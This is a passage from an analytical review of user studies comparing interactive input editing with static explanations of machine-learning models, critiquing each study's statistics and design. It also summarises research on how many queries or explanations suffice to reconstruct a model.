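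|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.63 | | 4.70 | 4.8 |
| Static, workings hidden | 5.18 | +0.55 [−0.3, 1.4] | 4.98 | 5.9 |
| Static, workings shown | 5.97 | +1.34 [0.5, 2.2] | 5.00 | 7.5 |
| Interactive, workings hidden | 6.94 | +2.31 [1.4, 3.2] | 5.34 | 10.0 |
| Interactive, workings shown | 7.50 | +2.87 [2.0, 3.7] | 5.39 | 11.9 |

The control group seems to have known almost nothing about the model. If the four questions about changes each had two options, as the published example does, random guessing would get about four and a half questions right in total. Yet the control group rated their own understanding at 4.70 on average, above the midpoint of the scale.

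The most relevant comparison is between participants who could edit the applicants but not see the model's workings and those who could see the workings but not edit. The group that could edit scored about one question higher (6.94 against 5.97). Cheng and colleagues do not test this difference, but the groups should be of similar size, so the margin of error is probably about 0.9, as it is for the comparisons with the control group. The advantage is therefore probably real, but it could be very small. Even so, a linear model is close to the best case for a static chart, because the chart shows exactly how the model reaches its decision.

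Cheng and colleagues write that all four versions significantly improved understanding, but their results table doesn't support this for the static version with hidden workings. They don't mark its gain of 0.55 as significant, and the interval includes zero. Participants may have learned something from looking through 20 decisions, but the experiment doesn't show that they did.

Cheng and colleagues' main comparison between interactive and static versions also needs a correction. They report an interactive advantage of 2.06 questions over a baseline of 4.88, but that baseline is about midway between the scores of the control group (4.63) and the static group with hidden workings (5.18). They appear to have counted the control group as static. Comparing the average of the two interactive groups with that of the two static groups in the table gives an advantage of about 1.6 questions, which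 is still large compared with the margin of error. The same correction reduces the benefit of showing the workings from 1.09 questions to about 0.7.

Editing helped because it lets a participant change one attribute alone and see whether the decision changes. In a static display, two applicants usually differ in many attributes at once, so a participant who wants to know what Unnamed Attribute 1 does must separate 15 effects using 20 cases. Since the model is linear, an attribute that helps one applicant helps them all, and a few dozen edits could be enough to find the direction of every effect. The main difficulty is that a participant who can't see the model's workings sees only which of the four decisions it reaches, so an edit too small to change the decision appears to do nothing.

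A text classifier is harder to cover this way because a person can try only a small part of its vocabulary. With a model like BERT, a word's effect can also depend on the words around it, so the same edit may have a different result in another review. The admissions experiment therefore shows what probing can do under good conditions, with few attributes and a model in which each attribute always has the same effect.

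Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiment changed the applicants' attributes, so it is a study of input editing, although Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, describe it as using sliders that set the weights in the explanation. Kölmel and colleagues also object that in many such comparisons the interactive group gets more information as well as more control. That objection applies here because participants who edited could see decisions on applicants who were not in the static display.

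### Extra time, and a quiz that people may have been able to look up

The interactive groups spent much longer on the task. Cheng and colleagues report a difference of 4.75 minutes, which falls to about 4.3 if the control group is left out of the static average. These times include exploring the interface and answering the quiz. Participants could take as long as they liked, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of editing from the effect of spending more time with the model.

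Differences in time spent could explain the whole ranking. Each of the four groups gained 0.4 to 0.5 of a question over the control group for every extra minute, and the static groups gained slightly more per minute than the interactive ones. But participants in the static groups may have stopped because they had nothing left to look at, in which case more time would not have helped them. People may also learn more from an interface that makes them want to continue. To find out, researchers would need to give the static and interactive groups the same fixed time.

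A more serious problem is that participants may have had the interface open during the quiz. Cheng and colleagues' description of the procedure says that participants explored the interface "and then completed a survey" that tested their understanding, which suggests that the quiz came after the exploring. But their results section describes the time measure as time spent using the interfaces "to answer quiz questions".

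If the interface was open during the quiz, participants with the interactive version could answer questions without understanding the model. They could find out whether 15 more points on the verbal or the quantitative exam would help an applicant more by entering both changes and comparing the decisions. They could predict the decision on a new applicant by copying in the 15 attributes and reading off the answer. The quiz would then partly measure whether participants bothered to look up answers, which they had a reason to do because Cheng and colleagues paid a bonus of up to $3 for correct answers on top of a base payment of $2. Participants with a static display might read an attribute's influence from the bar chart, but they couldn't enter the applicant in the question to get the model's decision.

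The interactive groups' scores show that most participants did not look up every answer, since anyone who did would have scored close to 12. But a minority doing so would be enough to produce the result. If a quarter of the interactive group with hidden workings had looked up every answer, and the rest had scored no better than the corresponding static group, the group's average would have been about 6.9, which is what Cheng and colleagues found. The spread of scores within each group would help show whether this happened, because participants who looked up every answer should form a cluster of nearly perfect scores, but Cheng and colleagues report only averages.

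Everyone in the hotel-review study had access to the model during the test, so this access could not favour one group. In the admissions experiment, access during the test would have helped only the groups that were supposed to have learned more.

### Choosing questions from a menu

In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment in which participants had no help during the final test. They also criticise Cheng and colleagues for not measuring what participants could guess before seeing an explanation. Random assignment makes that omission less serious than they suggest, because people with good intuitions should have ended up in all five groups. But measuring this beforehand does make the comparison more precise.

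Mindlin and colleagues used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Hase and Bansal used the same task for their tabular data. Mindlin and colleagues had first tried medical data with 80 computer science students, who struggled with the unfamiliar terms and could not remember numerical thresholds from one case to the next. The income data mostly has attributes with named values, such as occupation, which are easier to remember.

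The experiment had three parts. Participants first predicted the model's output for several people, using only their intuition. In the learning phase, they guessed the model's prediction for each new case, saw the real one and studied explanations of it. They then predicted the output for a slightly altered version of the case with the changes marked, a task called counterfactual simulation. Finally, they predicted the output for the people from the first part again, without access to predictions or explanations.

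The two groups differed only in how they got the explanations. One group received a written report with all the answers at once. The other picked questions from a menu and got the answers in a chat window. The questions covered the most and least important attributes, the changes that would flip the prediction, the conditions that would keep it the same, and the effect of changing a single attribute. The answers came from standard methods, including LIME and Anchor.

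Before the learning phase, the groups predicted the model's outputs about equally well. Afterwards, the group with the menu did better (p = 0.004). Mindlin and colleagues adjusted the scores for the difficulty of each case, so the advantage can't be read directly as percentage points. Their test statistic and group sizes imply that a randomly chosen person from the menu group would outscore a randomly chosen reader of the report about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the format made no difference. The p-value appears to come from a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.008, which is still fairly strong evidence.

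The groups did not differ significantly on the altered cases in the learning phase, although these came straight after the explanations. Perhaps these cases were too easy to separate the groups, since each differed only slightly from the case participants had just studied, or perhaps people remember better what they have asked for themselves. The groups also did not differ in their confidence or in how well they felt they understood the model, so people who chose their questions apparently learned more without noticing it. In the admissions experiment, by contrast, the interactive groups also rated their understanding higher.

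The result comes from 107 of the 200 people Mindlin and colleagues recruited, 54 with the report and 53 with the menu. As is common in online experiments, they removed people who did not finish, failed the attention checks or went through the study too fast. But they also removed anyone who justified a final prediction by "Work Life Balance", an attribute with a random value that they had added to every case. It had no effect on the model, and the explanations always ranked it as least important.

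Mindlin and colleagues treated reliance on this attribute as a sign of inattention, but it is also a sign that someone has not understood the model. Excluding people for it therefore selects participants partly by the outcome the experiment is meant to measure. The exclusions may also have affected the two groups differently. The report showed everyone who received it which attribute was least important, while people with the menu learned this only if they asked a question that revealed it. The rule could therefore have removed the less curious people from the menu group. The nearly equal group sizes do not rule this out, because they don't show what kind of people were excluded from each group. An analysis of everyone who finished the study would be more convincing.

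The experiment also differs from free editing because participants chose from prepared questions and could not submit an invented person to the model. The report contained every answer available from the menu, so the menu group's better results cannot be due to extra information. That group may have done better because its members received the information in small pieces and could skip what they didn't need. Mindlin and colleagues suggest that the full report may have overwhelmed its readers. Their result supports letting people direct an explanation, as Weld and Bansal proposed, but it is only indirect evidence for letting them edit inputs.

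The menu question closest to input editing was what would happen if one attribute changed and the others stayed the same. A typical answer was that changing a person's investment outcome to a major gain would switch the prediction to over $50,000. Mindlin and colleagues compared the 15 people in the menu group who improved most with 15 who did not improve. Those who improved asked more questions overall and asked this one much more often. They typically found out which attributes mattered most before asking about changes to single attributes, while the others more often began with single changes and stopped sooner. The comparison is small, and the pattern could simply mean that motivated people both ask more and learn more. Oddly, both sets of people rated the question about changing one attribute as the least useful on the menu.

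## The view that explanations tell people what their own edits would miss

People who edit an input have to choose what to change, and they may never try the changes that matter. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts by whether they are about Christianity or atheism. It classified 94% of held-out test posts correctly, but for one post LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Someone checking this classifier by hand would probably start by deleting "God" or "church" and might never try deleting "Posting".

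LIME found these words through random deletions, so its explanation summarises queries the reader did not have to make. The summary's value depends on how many queries it replaces and whether the reader would have thought of them.

### How single edits can mislead

Take a logistic regression whose inputs are plain word counts. It converts its weighted sum $s$ into the probability $p$ that the review is fake:

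$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Suppose "husband" has a weight of 0.9 towards fake and a review contains it once. Deleting it lowers $s$ by 0.9, whatever else is in the review. How far the confidence falls depends on where it started:

| Confidence in "fake" before | $s$ before | $s$ after | Confidence in "fake" after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96.8% | 3.41 | 2.51 | 92.5% |
| 62.2% | 0.50 | −0.40 | 40.1% |

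The deletion lowers the probability by about 4 points in the confident review, where it looks minor, but by 22 points in the other, where it flips the prediction. The curve that turns $s$ into a probability is nearly flat close to 100%, so deleting an important word there barely changes the probability.

The same problem affects the angry hotel review, where changing "looked nice" to "were nice" lowered the confidence by only 1.3 points, to 96.8%. If the classifier was a logistic regression of this kind, that edit lowered $s$ by about 0.53. In the review that started at 62.2%, the same drop in $s$ would have lowered the confidence to 49% and flipped the prediction.

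An editor could correct for this by converting each percentage back into $s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, but few people would do that in their heads. A list of the model's weights makes the conversion unnecessary, because the weight of "husband" is 0.9 in every review.

LIME's scores only partly solve the problem, because LIME also works with probabilities. They help because LIME makes much bigger changes than most people would. According to *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020), LIME creates each copy of the review by picking a random number between one and the number of distinct words, then deleting that many, so the average copy loses about half of them. At LIME's default setting, a copy that has lost half its words still counts about half as much as one that is nearly complete. Many of the copies will therefore be well away from the flat part of the curve.

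Single edits can also mislead when either of two words is enough to produce the same label. Suppose a model labels a review fake if it contains "husband" or "luxury", and genuine otherwise. If a review of 100 distinct words contains both, deleting either one alone doesn't change the label because the other is still there. Someone who deletes each word in turn, restoring it before trying the next, will never see the label change and may conclude that no word matters. Deleting words in pairs would reveal that these two do, but they might have to try all 4,950 pairs to find them.

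LIME deletes both "husband" and "luxury" in about a third of its copies (some 1,700 of 5,000), and the prediction flips in all of these. Mardaoui and Garreau derive a formula for the scores LIME's results converge to as the number of copies grows. For this model at the default setting, the formula gives the two words scores of about 0.36 each and every other word a score near zero, so LIME highlights the right two words.

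The scores do not show how the two words combine. If the model required both words before it labelled a review fake, LIME would highlight the same two, with scores of about 0.64. If LIME gave all its copies equal weight, the scores would be about 0.5 for both models, and a reader could not tell the models apart. Someone editing the review could tell them apart by deleting only "husband", which flips the prediction only if the model needs both words. The highlights and the edits provide different information here, so a person would do best with both.

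A methodical editor could also find the pair without help by deleting whole sentences and then narrowing down, but Arora and colleagues' editing rules left participants little room to do this.

### How many queries an explanation can replace

Security researchers have worked out how many queries it takes to learn a model completely. They are concerned about theft, since a company that charges for each prediction loses money if a customer can copy the model from its answers.

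A logistic regression with $d$ inputs has $d$ unknown weights and one unknown constant. Each confidence value, converted back into $s$, gives one linear equation in these unknowns, so $d+1$ queries are necessary and sufficient to find them, as long as no query's equation follows from the others (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016, *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*). Tramèr and colleagues copied several models this way, using 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies made the same predictions as the originals on every input the researchers checked.

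Those models had at most 112 inputs. A text classifier has one for every word in its vocabulary, so finding the weights for a vocabulary of 5,000 words would take 5,001 queries. Finding only the weights for the words in one review with 100 distinct words would still take 101. Participants in the hotel-review study saw the model's output for only about 225 texts.

This comparison overstates the editors' disadvantage. A person can predict a model reasonably well without knowing all 5,000 weights, because most words are rare or have little influence, and knowing the 20 strongest would be a good start. On the other hand, the count applies only to someone who solves the equations without error and never wastes a query, which no participant could do.

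Explanations can reduce the count dramatically. In Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, the explanation is the model's gradient at a given input. The gradient of a purely linear model is simply its list of weights, so one explanation reveals everything. For a logistic regression $f$ without a constant, it takes one gradient and one confidence value:

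$$w=\frac{\nabla f(x)}{f(x)\,(1-f(x))}$$

With 784 inputs, one such query replaces 784 ordinary ones. The denominator corrects for the flat part of the curve. It is 0.031 at a confidence of 96.8% and 0.235 at 62.2%, so uncorrected gradients would make "husband" look more than seven times weaker in the confident review. Showing gradients instead of edits solves that problem only if someone makes the correction.

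Milli and colleagues also prove that, under some assumptions about the weights, an algorithm can learn a neural network with one hidden layer of $h$ units using a number of gradient queries that grows roughly as $h \log h$. With ordinary queries, the number must grow at least as $dh$. Each unit outputs a weighted sum of the inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network behaves like a linear model and its gradient stays the same. The algorithm moves along a random line through the input space and searches for the points where the gradient jumps. Each jump gives the weights of the unit that switched, except for their sign, which a later step works out.

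The saving is large because a gradient contains $d$ numbers and a prediction only one. Milli and colleagues show that an attacker without access to gradients can estimate one by changing each of the $d$ inputs very slightly and noting the effect on the prediction. A gradient thus summarizes about $d$ tiny edits, much as LIME's scores summarize several thousand large ones.

The reduction in queries shrinks as models get more complex. To copy a small network that classifies handwritten digits with 95% accuracy, Milli and colleagues needed 10 gradient queries or 1,000 ordinary ones. For two larger networks that classify photographs, gradients reduced the number only about tenfold. BERT is larger still and works on text, so these results are weak evidence of how far gradients would reduce the number of queries needed to copy it.

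Often a person wants to know only one thing about a model, such as whether it uses the word "husband" at all. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, count the queries needed to answer this kind of question when the auditor sees the predicted class but not the confidence. If the classifier is linear, one counterfactual explanation (the closest input that gets a different prediction) is enough. The line from the original input to the counterfactual is parallel to the model's weight vector, so if both inputs have the same amount of "husband", the word's weight is zero. Without explanations, the best approach they consider is to learn the whole classifier, which takes a number of queries roughly proportional to the number of features, $d$.

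This single query is of limited use for text. The closest input changes every word that has a weight, most of them by a fraction, and a review can't contain "husband" 0.97 times. A readable counterfactual changes only a few whole words, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the others.

Yadav and colleagues also examine anchors, which are regions around an input where the prediction stays the same. In the worst case, even a correct anchor can save the auditor no queries, because it covers only inputs whose class the auditor could already have worked out. In their experiments, typical anchors did save queries.

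In *SoK*, a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) urge care with savings of this kind. They point out that the right comparison is the same attacker with and without the explanation, but many of the studies also changed the method of attack when they added the explanation. The benefit also varied widely. One attack used the predicted class and LIME or a similar method. It copied simple models of tabular data well but failed with pixel-level explanations of images.

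That attack took 100 queries to copy a logistic regression trained on breast cancer data. Tramèr and colleagues needed only 11 queries to copy a breast cancer model with 10 inputs, using confidence values and no explanations. The data sets may differ, but the gap suggests that an exact confidence value can be more useful to an attacker than an explanation. The control group in the hotel-review study also saw confidence values, so the explanations could add less than if participants had seen only "fake" or "genuine".

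### Three inputs and a decision tree

All of these counts are for programs that pick their queries well and remember every answer. In *Why and why not explanations improve the intelligibility of context-aware intelligent systems*, Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) tested people in one of the earliest randomised comparisons between asking one's own what-if questions and receiving explanations.

Their participants had to learn a decision tree, a model that reaches its output through a series of simple tests on the inputs. It took three numbers, labelled A, B and C, and produced the output a or b. With such abstract labels, nobody could answer from general knowledge. Participants learned from 24 examples and then took tests without any explanations. Lim and colleagues assigned them to one of five groups:

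- "Why" explanations gave the reasons for the output.
- "Why Not" explanations gave the reasons why the other output had not occurred.
- "How To" explanations gave the conditions that would produce a chosen output.
- "What If" let participants enter values and see the result.
- A control group got no explanations.

The What If group is closest to input editing. Lim and colleagues expected it to struggle because they thought novices would pick poor examples to try. According to the summary in *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022), the What If participants had no advantage over the control group. The Why explanations did improve understanding.

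The result fits the prediction but doesn't show that poorly chosen queries were to blame. People can already learn a lot about a model with three inputs from 24 examples, so even well-chosen queries may have added little. Separating these explanations would require looking at the values people entered. It is also possible that What If helped a little and the experiment was too small to detect it.

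In the admissions experiment by Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, people who could edit did much better than the control group. Editing could teach people more there, because the model had 15 attributes and the control group had seen no decisions. The experiment by Lim and colleagues used a much simpler model, but it gives clearer evidence of what people had learned, because nobody could look up answers during the tests.

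### Feeding aliens

Kuhl and colleagues built an online game to measure what explanations add when all players choose their own inputs. The player runs a zoo for small aliens and has to find out what to feed them. In each of 12 rounds, the player chooses zero to six leaves from each of five plants. A model then predicts how well the aliens will do on this diet, and the pack grows or shrinks by up to ten aliens. It starts with 20 and cannot fall below two.

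After every second round, all players see a summary of their last two choices and the results. Half also see a counterfactual for each choice, which is a slightly different selection that would have produced a better result. A program computes these counterfactuals from the model. The other half serve as the control group and get no explanations, but they probe the model just as much.

In the first experiment, more leaves of plant 2 (up to five) made the aliens thrive, but only if the player also chose one or two leaves of plant 4 and at least four of plant 5. This is a harder version of the two-word problem. Plant 2 has an effect in only six of the 49 possible combinations of plants 4 and 5, so a player who varies plant 2 alone will usually see no change and may conclude that it doesn't matter.

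By the last round, none of the 19 players in the control group had raised their pack above the minimum of two. The 20 players with counterfactuals improved steadily and were significantly ahead from the ninth round. Afterwards, Kuhl and colleagues asked everyone which plants mattered and which did not. Across both questions, players with counterfactuals classified about 6.2 out of ten correctly, compared with 4.3 for the control group.

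Kuhl and colleagues then dropped the condition on plant 5 and repeated the experiment with new players, 43 of whom they included in the analysis. This time some of the control group learned to grow their packs. Players with counterfactuals still did better, with a significant lead from the fifth round. But the groups were about equally good at naming the plants that mattered, with 6.0 and 5.9 correct out of ten. Kuhl and colleagues warn that this score may be too crude, because all the players with counterfactuals recognised that plant 2 mattered, but only 57% of the control group did.

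Pack size is a doubtful measure of understanding in this game, because a player can copy the suggested selection in the next round and get a better result without knowing which plants were responsible. Arora and colleagues removed the explanations before each test review, but players in this game kept getting suggestions almost until the end. Their answers to questions about the plants are better evidence, since they could not answer by copying alone. Those answers clearly favour counterfactuals in the first experiment but hardly favour them in the second. This is what we would expect if counterfactuals teach most when people's own choices reveal almost nothing, though two experiments with about 20 people per group can only suggest it.

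*For Better or Worse* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2023) later used the simpler rule again with 158 players in four groups. One group saw alternatives that would have gone better, as before. Another saw alternatives that would have gone worse, a third saw one of each, and the control group saw none.

| Alternatives shown | Result in the game | Plants classified correctly (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Ahead of the control group from round 4 | 6.6 |
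| One better, one worse | Ahead of the control group in the last five rounds | 6.0 |
| Worse | No significant difference from the control group | 5.2 |
| None | | 6.7 |

If explanations helped only by saving queries, the worse alternatives should have helped too, since each one also shows the result of a query the player didn't have to make. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that the better alternatives worked because they matched what players were trying to do. But copying would produce the same pattern, because a player can gain only by copying a better selection. The worse alternatives may also have been less informative. Most selections in this game fail, so a player who has just made a poor choice learns little from seeing another.

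The scores for naming the plants are inconclusive. The control group, which had seen no explanations, scored highest. Kuhl and colleagues think this is because they excluded "I do not know" answers, which were common in the control group, so only its more knowledgeable members counted. That is plausible, and it means we can learn very little from comparing the other groups with the control group. Among players who got explanations, those who saw better alternatives scored significantly higher than those who saw worse ones.

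Kuhl and colleagues contrast their first results with the failure of What If in the experiment by Lim and colleagues. They credit the difference to their task, saying it was more engaging and alternated between action and feedback. A simpler difference is that the What If participants had to think of their own queries, while a program picked the extra ones in the Alien Zoo. Both results are consistent with the view that people gain from queries they would not have chosen themselves.

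### When the summary is wrong or too narrow

Those who favour probing can accept that people miss important edits and still doubt that explanations solve the problem. An explanation saves queries only if it is accurate and also applies to inputs other than the one it explains.

The hotel-review study shows how much the range of inputs matters. If Arora and colleagues used LIME's usual 5,000 copies for every display, each LIME participant saw the results of roughly 850,000 queries in training, yet did no better at test than the control group. The cue words, which did help, were based on just 13,700 queries. LIME's queries covered only the neighbourhood of one text at a time, a limitation Ribeiro and colleagues were aware of.

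Their remedy is to choose which inputs to explain. The program first explains many inputs and works out which words matter in most of them. It then builds a small set by repeatedly adding the input whose explanation adds new words with the greatest total importance. This procedure always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage. Arora and colleagues do not report choosing their training reviews this way, so LIME might have done better with reviews chosen for the purpose.

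Accuracy is harder to judge, because an inaccurate explanation looks like an accurate one. Mardaoui and Garreau found that LIME's scores depend on a setting that controls how quickly altered copies of a text lose weight as words are removed, and they know of no principled way to choose it. In one of their examples, the word "came" counted against the prediction at one setting and in favour of it at another. A reader who saw only one of these explanations would have no reason to suspect this. Yadav and colleagues likewise assume, in their single-query result, that whoever supplies the counterfactual is telling the truth.

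*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) examines whether an outsider could detect false explanations from only a model's decisions and the explanations that come with them. The main obstacle is that each explanation may cover a very small region, as is typical for models with many inputs, which makes checking impossible without fuller access to the model. Someone who can query the model is better placed, because they can delete a highlighted word and see whether the confidence falls as the score implies. But each check uses one of the queries that the explanation was supposed to save.

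## The view that interaction changes impressions more than predictions

Trying out a model may make people feel that they understand it without helping them predict what it will do. In several experiments, interactive tools changed how people rated the model or the tool, but not how well they did on the task. However, interaction raised both test scores and felt understanding in the admissions experiment by Cheng and colleagues, and it raised only test scores in the menu experiment by Mindlin and colleagues. But both experiments used tables of personal details, and interaction produced no measured gain in prediction in the experiment that tests the idea most directly on text.

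### A text box and a model that adds up word scores

Schuff and colleagues used a model that looks up each word of a sentence in a public dictionary of positive and negative words and adds up the scores. It predicts "positive" if the total is above zero and "negative" otherwise. They chose it over a modern neural network because the word scores explain the model's predictions exactly, so an inaccurate explanation could not be the cause of a poor result. The model makes systematic mistakes. It labels "Not bad!" negative because it scores each word separately. It also labels "I do not like it!" negative but "I don't like it!" positive.

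Participants first saw 20 short restaurant reviews with the model's predictions, half of which were wrong. Depending on their group, they saw the word scores as a heatmap, as a bar chart or not at all, and half of the groups also had the text box, which returned a prediction in the same format. Everyone then predicted the model's output for 20 new sentences, half of which the model again got wrong. Finally, they rated how predictable the model seemed by scoring statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give" on a seven-point scale.

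Each of these six groups had 25 people, recruited on Mechanical Turk. Another two groups of 25 saw predictions from noisy versions of the model, without explanations or a text box. These versions added a random number to each word's score, which made the model harder to predict.

The table gives the p-value for each factor's effect on correct predictions and on felt predictability:

| Factor | Correct predictions | Felt predictability |
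|---|---|---|
| Using the text box | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Explanation format | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Combination of box and format | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Noise | below 0.01 | 0.67 |

Neither the box nor the explanations reliably improved predictions. Among people who saw no explanations, those who used the box predicted an estimated 2 percentage points more of the sentences correctly (95% interval about −4 to +8). Among people who didn't use the box, those who saw a heatmap did an estimated 5 points better (−1 to +11).

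The effects on how predictable the model felt were small and depended mostly on the explanation's format. Among people who didn't use the box, those with heatmaps rated the model about 0.3 points more predictable than those with bar charts, although both displays showed the same scores. The box raised the rating by about 0.25 points for people with bar charts, but seems to have lowered it slightly for people with heatmaps. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an explanation's look affects impressions than that interaction affects them. Schuff and colleagues also report that, without the box, ratings differed between bar charts and no explanation (p = 0.047), but this is doubtful because their table of estimates gives p = 0.44 for what appears to be the same comparison.

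Typing into the box may have added little to what participants could learn from the training sentences, which Schuff and colleagues chose to show the model's typical mistakes. The model classified every training sentence with the separate word "not" as negative and every one with a contraction such as "wasn't" as positive. Participants who noticed these two rules could, without typing anything, correctly predict the model's output for nine of the 20 test sentences, including seven of the ten that it gets wrong. The explanations were also limited, because both displays showed how much each word mattered but not which class it favoured.

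### People who had the box and never used it

Of the 75 people who had the box, 16 (21.3%) never used it. Schuff and colleagues counted them as non-interactive, along with the people who had no box, so their analysis compares people who typed something with people who didn't. Random assignment made the original groups alike on average, but it could not do so for the new groups, because the 16 chose not to type.

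The direction of the bias depends on who these 16 people were. If they were the least motivated, they probably also predicted badly, so moving them raises the interactive group's average, lowers the other group's, and makes the box look better than it is. Suppose the box doesn't improve predictions, and people inclined to use it get 70% of the sentences right while people inclined to ignore it get 60%. Both groups would average 67.9% before the regrouping. Afterward, the interactive group would average 70% and the other 66.5%, so the box would seem to help by 3.5 points. But perhaps the 16 ignored the box because they had already worked out the model from the examples. If they got 80% right, the same box would seem to lower accuracy by 3.5 points, and a real benefit of that size would be hidden.

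Low motivation seems the more likely explanation, since people who took longer over their predictions got more of them right. If so, the bias favours the box, which makes the lack of a benefit more convincing. But studies of other tools suggest that some non-users are capable people who see no need for help. *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024) reports why nine people never opened an explanation. Four saw no need for one, three had not noticed the button, and two didn't want to be distracted from the problem they were solving. In *Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations* (2021), only 48% of the people with the most interactive explanations used any of the options, and those who did were less familiar with charts than those who didn't.

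A fairer analysis would compare everyone who had the box, whether or not they used it, with everyone who didn't have it. This measures the effect of offering the box. Dividing that effect by 0.787, the share who used the box, estimates its effect on the people who used it, provided that an unused box makes no difference. Schuff and colleagues do not report this comparison.

They also adjusted for several things that the box could have changed, including trust in the model and the time people spent on their predictions. If typing made people think longer about each prediction and so score better, the analysis would attribute the improvement to the extra time. The problem is worse for felt predictability, because that analysis adjusts for a second questionnaire that measures nearly the same thing (the correlation between the two is 0.86). This could hide or distort much of the displays' effect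 on people's impressions.

### Feeling able to predict a model

Across all 200 participants, ratings of how predictable the model felt had almost no relation to the share of correct predictions (r = 0.05, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). Schuff and colleagues nevertheless report that people who found the model more predictable also predicted it better, a result that comes from comparing people with similar levels of trust. People who found the model predictable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it more made worse predictions, which roughly cancels out the positive relation in the simple correlation.

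The gap between impressions and predictions was clearest with the noisy models. Noise lowered participants' rate of correct predictions by an estimated 15 percentage points or so at the medium level and about 17 at the high level, but it did not detectably change how predictable they felt the model was. Schuff and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to overestimate how well one understands the way something works. People can easily tell whether a restaurant review is positive, and participants may have mistaken this ability for knowledge of the model.

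Another of their experiments fits this explanation. It used a fictional system that sorted coloured shapes into classes A and B, so participants had no opinion about the right answer. They rated the most consistent version about two points more predictable than the least consistent one. But inconsistency is also easier to notice in a few simple shapes than in 20 sentences, most of which appear only once.

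Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, found a similar gap with a larger interactive tool. Their 70 participants, half human resources employees and half job seekers, used a dashboard to check whether a system that recommends jobs disadvantaged some groups. They could choose which groups to compare and how much each fairness measure counted towards an overall score. One measure was the share of candidates whose recommendation would change if, for instance, their gender were different.

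In a study by Verheyden and colleagues, how well people felt they understood an interactive dashboard was only weakly related to their scores on a test about it (a rank correlation of 0.26). The feeling was more strongly related to how familiar they already were with fairness measures (0.51). The amount of clicking and browsing predicted neither the feeling nor the scores. Seven people named a graph of how the candidates' attributes were related as the most helpful part, but only two of them had used it for the task it was designed for. The median test score rose only from 39.6% to 43.2% after an average of 17 minutes with the tasks. The study had no group with a static display, so it shows that users of an interactive tool can misjudge their own understanding, but not that the interaction causes this.

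### Decisions made with a model's help

Two other experiments measured whether participants made correct decisions about a person or a picture when they could see the model's prediction. People often treat these experiments as evidence against interactive explanations, but participants did not have to predict the model's output.

The larger of these, *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021), used three tasks. In the text task, participants read a short online biography and chose the person's profession from five options, such as surgeon or teacher. In the other two, they read a defendant's details and predicted whether the defendant would break the terms of pretrial release (in one task) or reoffend within two years (in the other).

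A linear model supplied the advice. The static version showed the model's prediction and coloured the important words or details. In the interactive version, people could also delete words by clicking on them, or change a defendant's details with sliders and menus, and see how the prediction changed. This version also showed the model's numerical weights, so it gave people more information as well as more control.

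Each task had six groups of 216 people. The groups received different combinations of static, interactive or no help during a short training phase and during the 20 decisions that followed. Interactive explanations did not lead to more accurate decisions than static ones in any task. On the biographies, people who had help while deciding did better than people who had none, but static help worked as well as interactive help. Interactive help also did not make people less likely to follow the model when it was wrong.

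Liu and colleagues found that interaction changed impressions in the two defendant tasks, where people considered the interactive help more useful than the static help. In the biography task, which used text, they found no change in impressions (p = 0.6) or decisions.

When asked which three details had most influenced their decisions, the interactive groups in the defendant tasks were more likely than the static groups to name age and type of offence in one task, and race and sex in the other. Liu and colleagues worry that interaction may reinforce people's biases, though they call this finding preliminary. They also note that race was among the details most closely related to reoffending in that data set, so the attention to it may have been partly justified.

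*Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) studied a classifier that identifies birds by matching patches of a photograph with patches of similar training photographs. Participants had to accept or reject its label. The static version showed five matching photographs with the matching patches marked. In the interactive version, participants could also choose which patches the model should use, and then see its new label and new matches. In one example, the model mistakes a cardinal for a summer tanager when it uses only patches of the body, but labels it correctly once the user adds the beak. Leaving out a patch is much like deleting a word, so choosing patches comes close to editing the input.

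The 18 participants, most of them graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions. They were right 72.68% of the time with static explanations and 73.57% with interactive ones, a difference well within the margin of error. Half of the labels were wrong, so guessing would have given 50%. Nguyen and colleagues also broke down the interactive results by what happened to the label when people changed the patches:

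| Original label | Label after the change | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Stayed the same | 90.80% |
| Right | Became wrong | 75.21% |
| Wrong | Stayed the same | 52.55% |
| Wrong | Became another wrong label | 62.11% |
| Wrong | Became right | 65.43% |

Participants seem to have trusted a label more when it stayed the same after their changes. That helps if the label is right and hurts if it is wrong, which may be why the overall benefit was so small. The photographs in each row may also have differed in difficulty. If the first explanation is correct, participants did learn that the model's label didn't depend on the patches they had changed, but they couldn't tell from this whether the label was right.

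This limits what both experiments can show about understanding. Someone could learn to predict a model perfectly but make no better decisions because they still don't know when it is wrong. Decisions can also improve without any understanding. On biographies similar to its training data, the model Liu and colleagues used was right about 84% of the time, while people without help were right 63.5% of the time, so a person who copied every answer would gain about 20 points. So the two null results are evidence that interaction did not help people use these models, but they don't show whether it helped people predict them.

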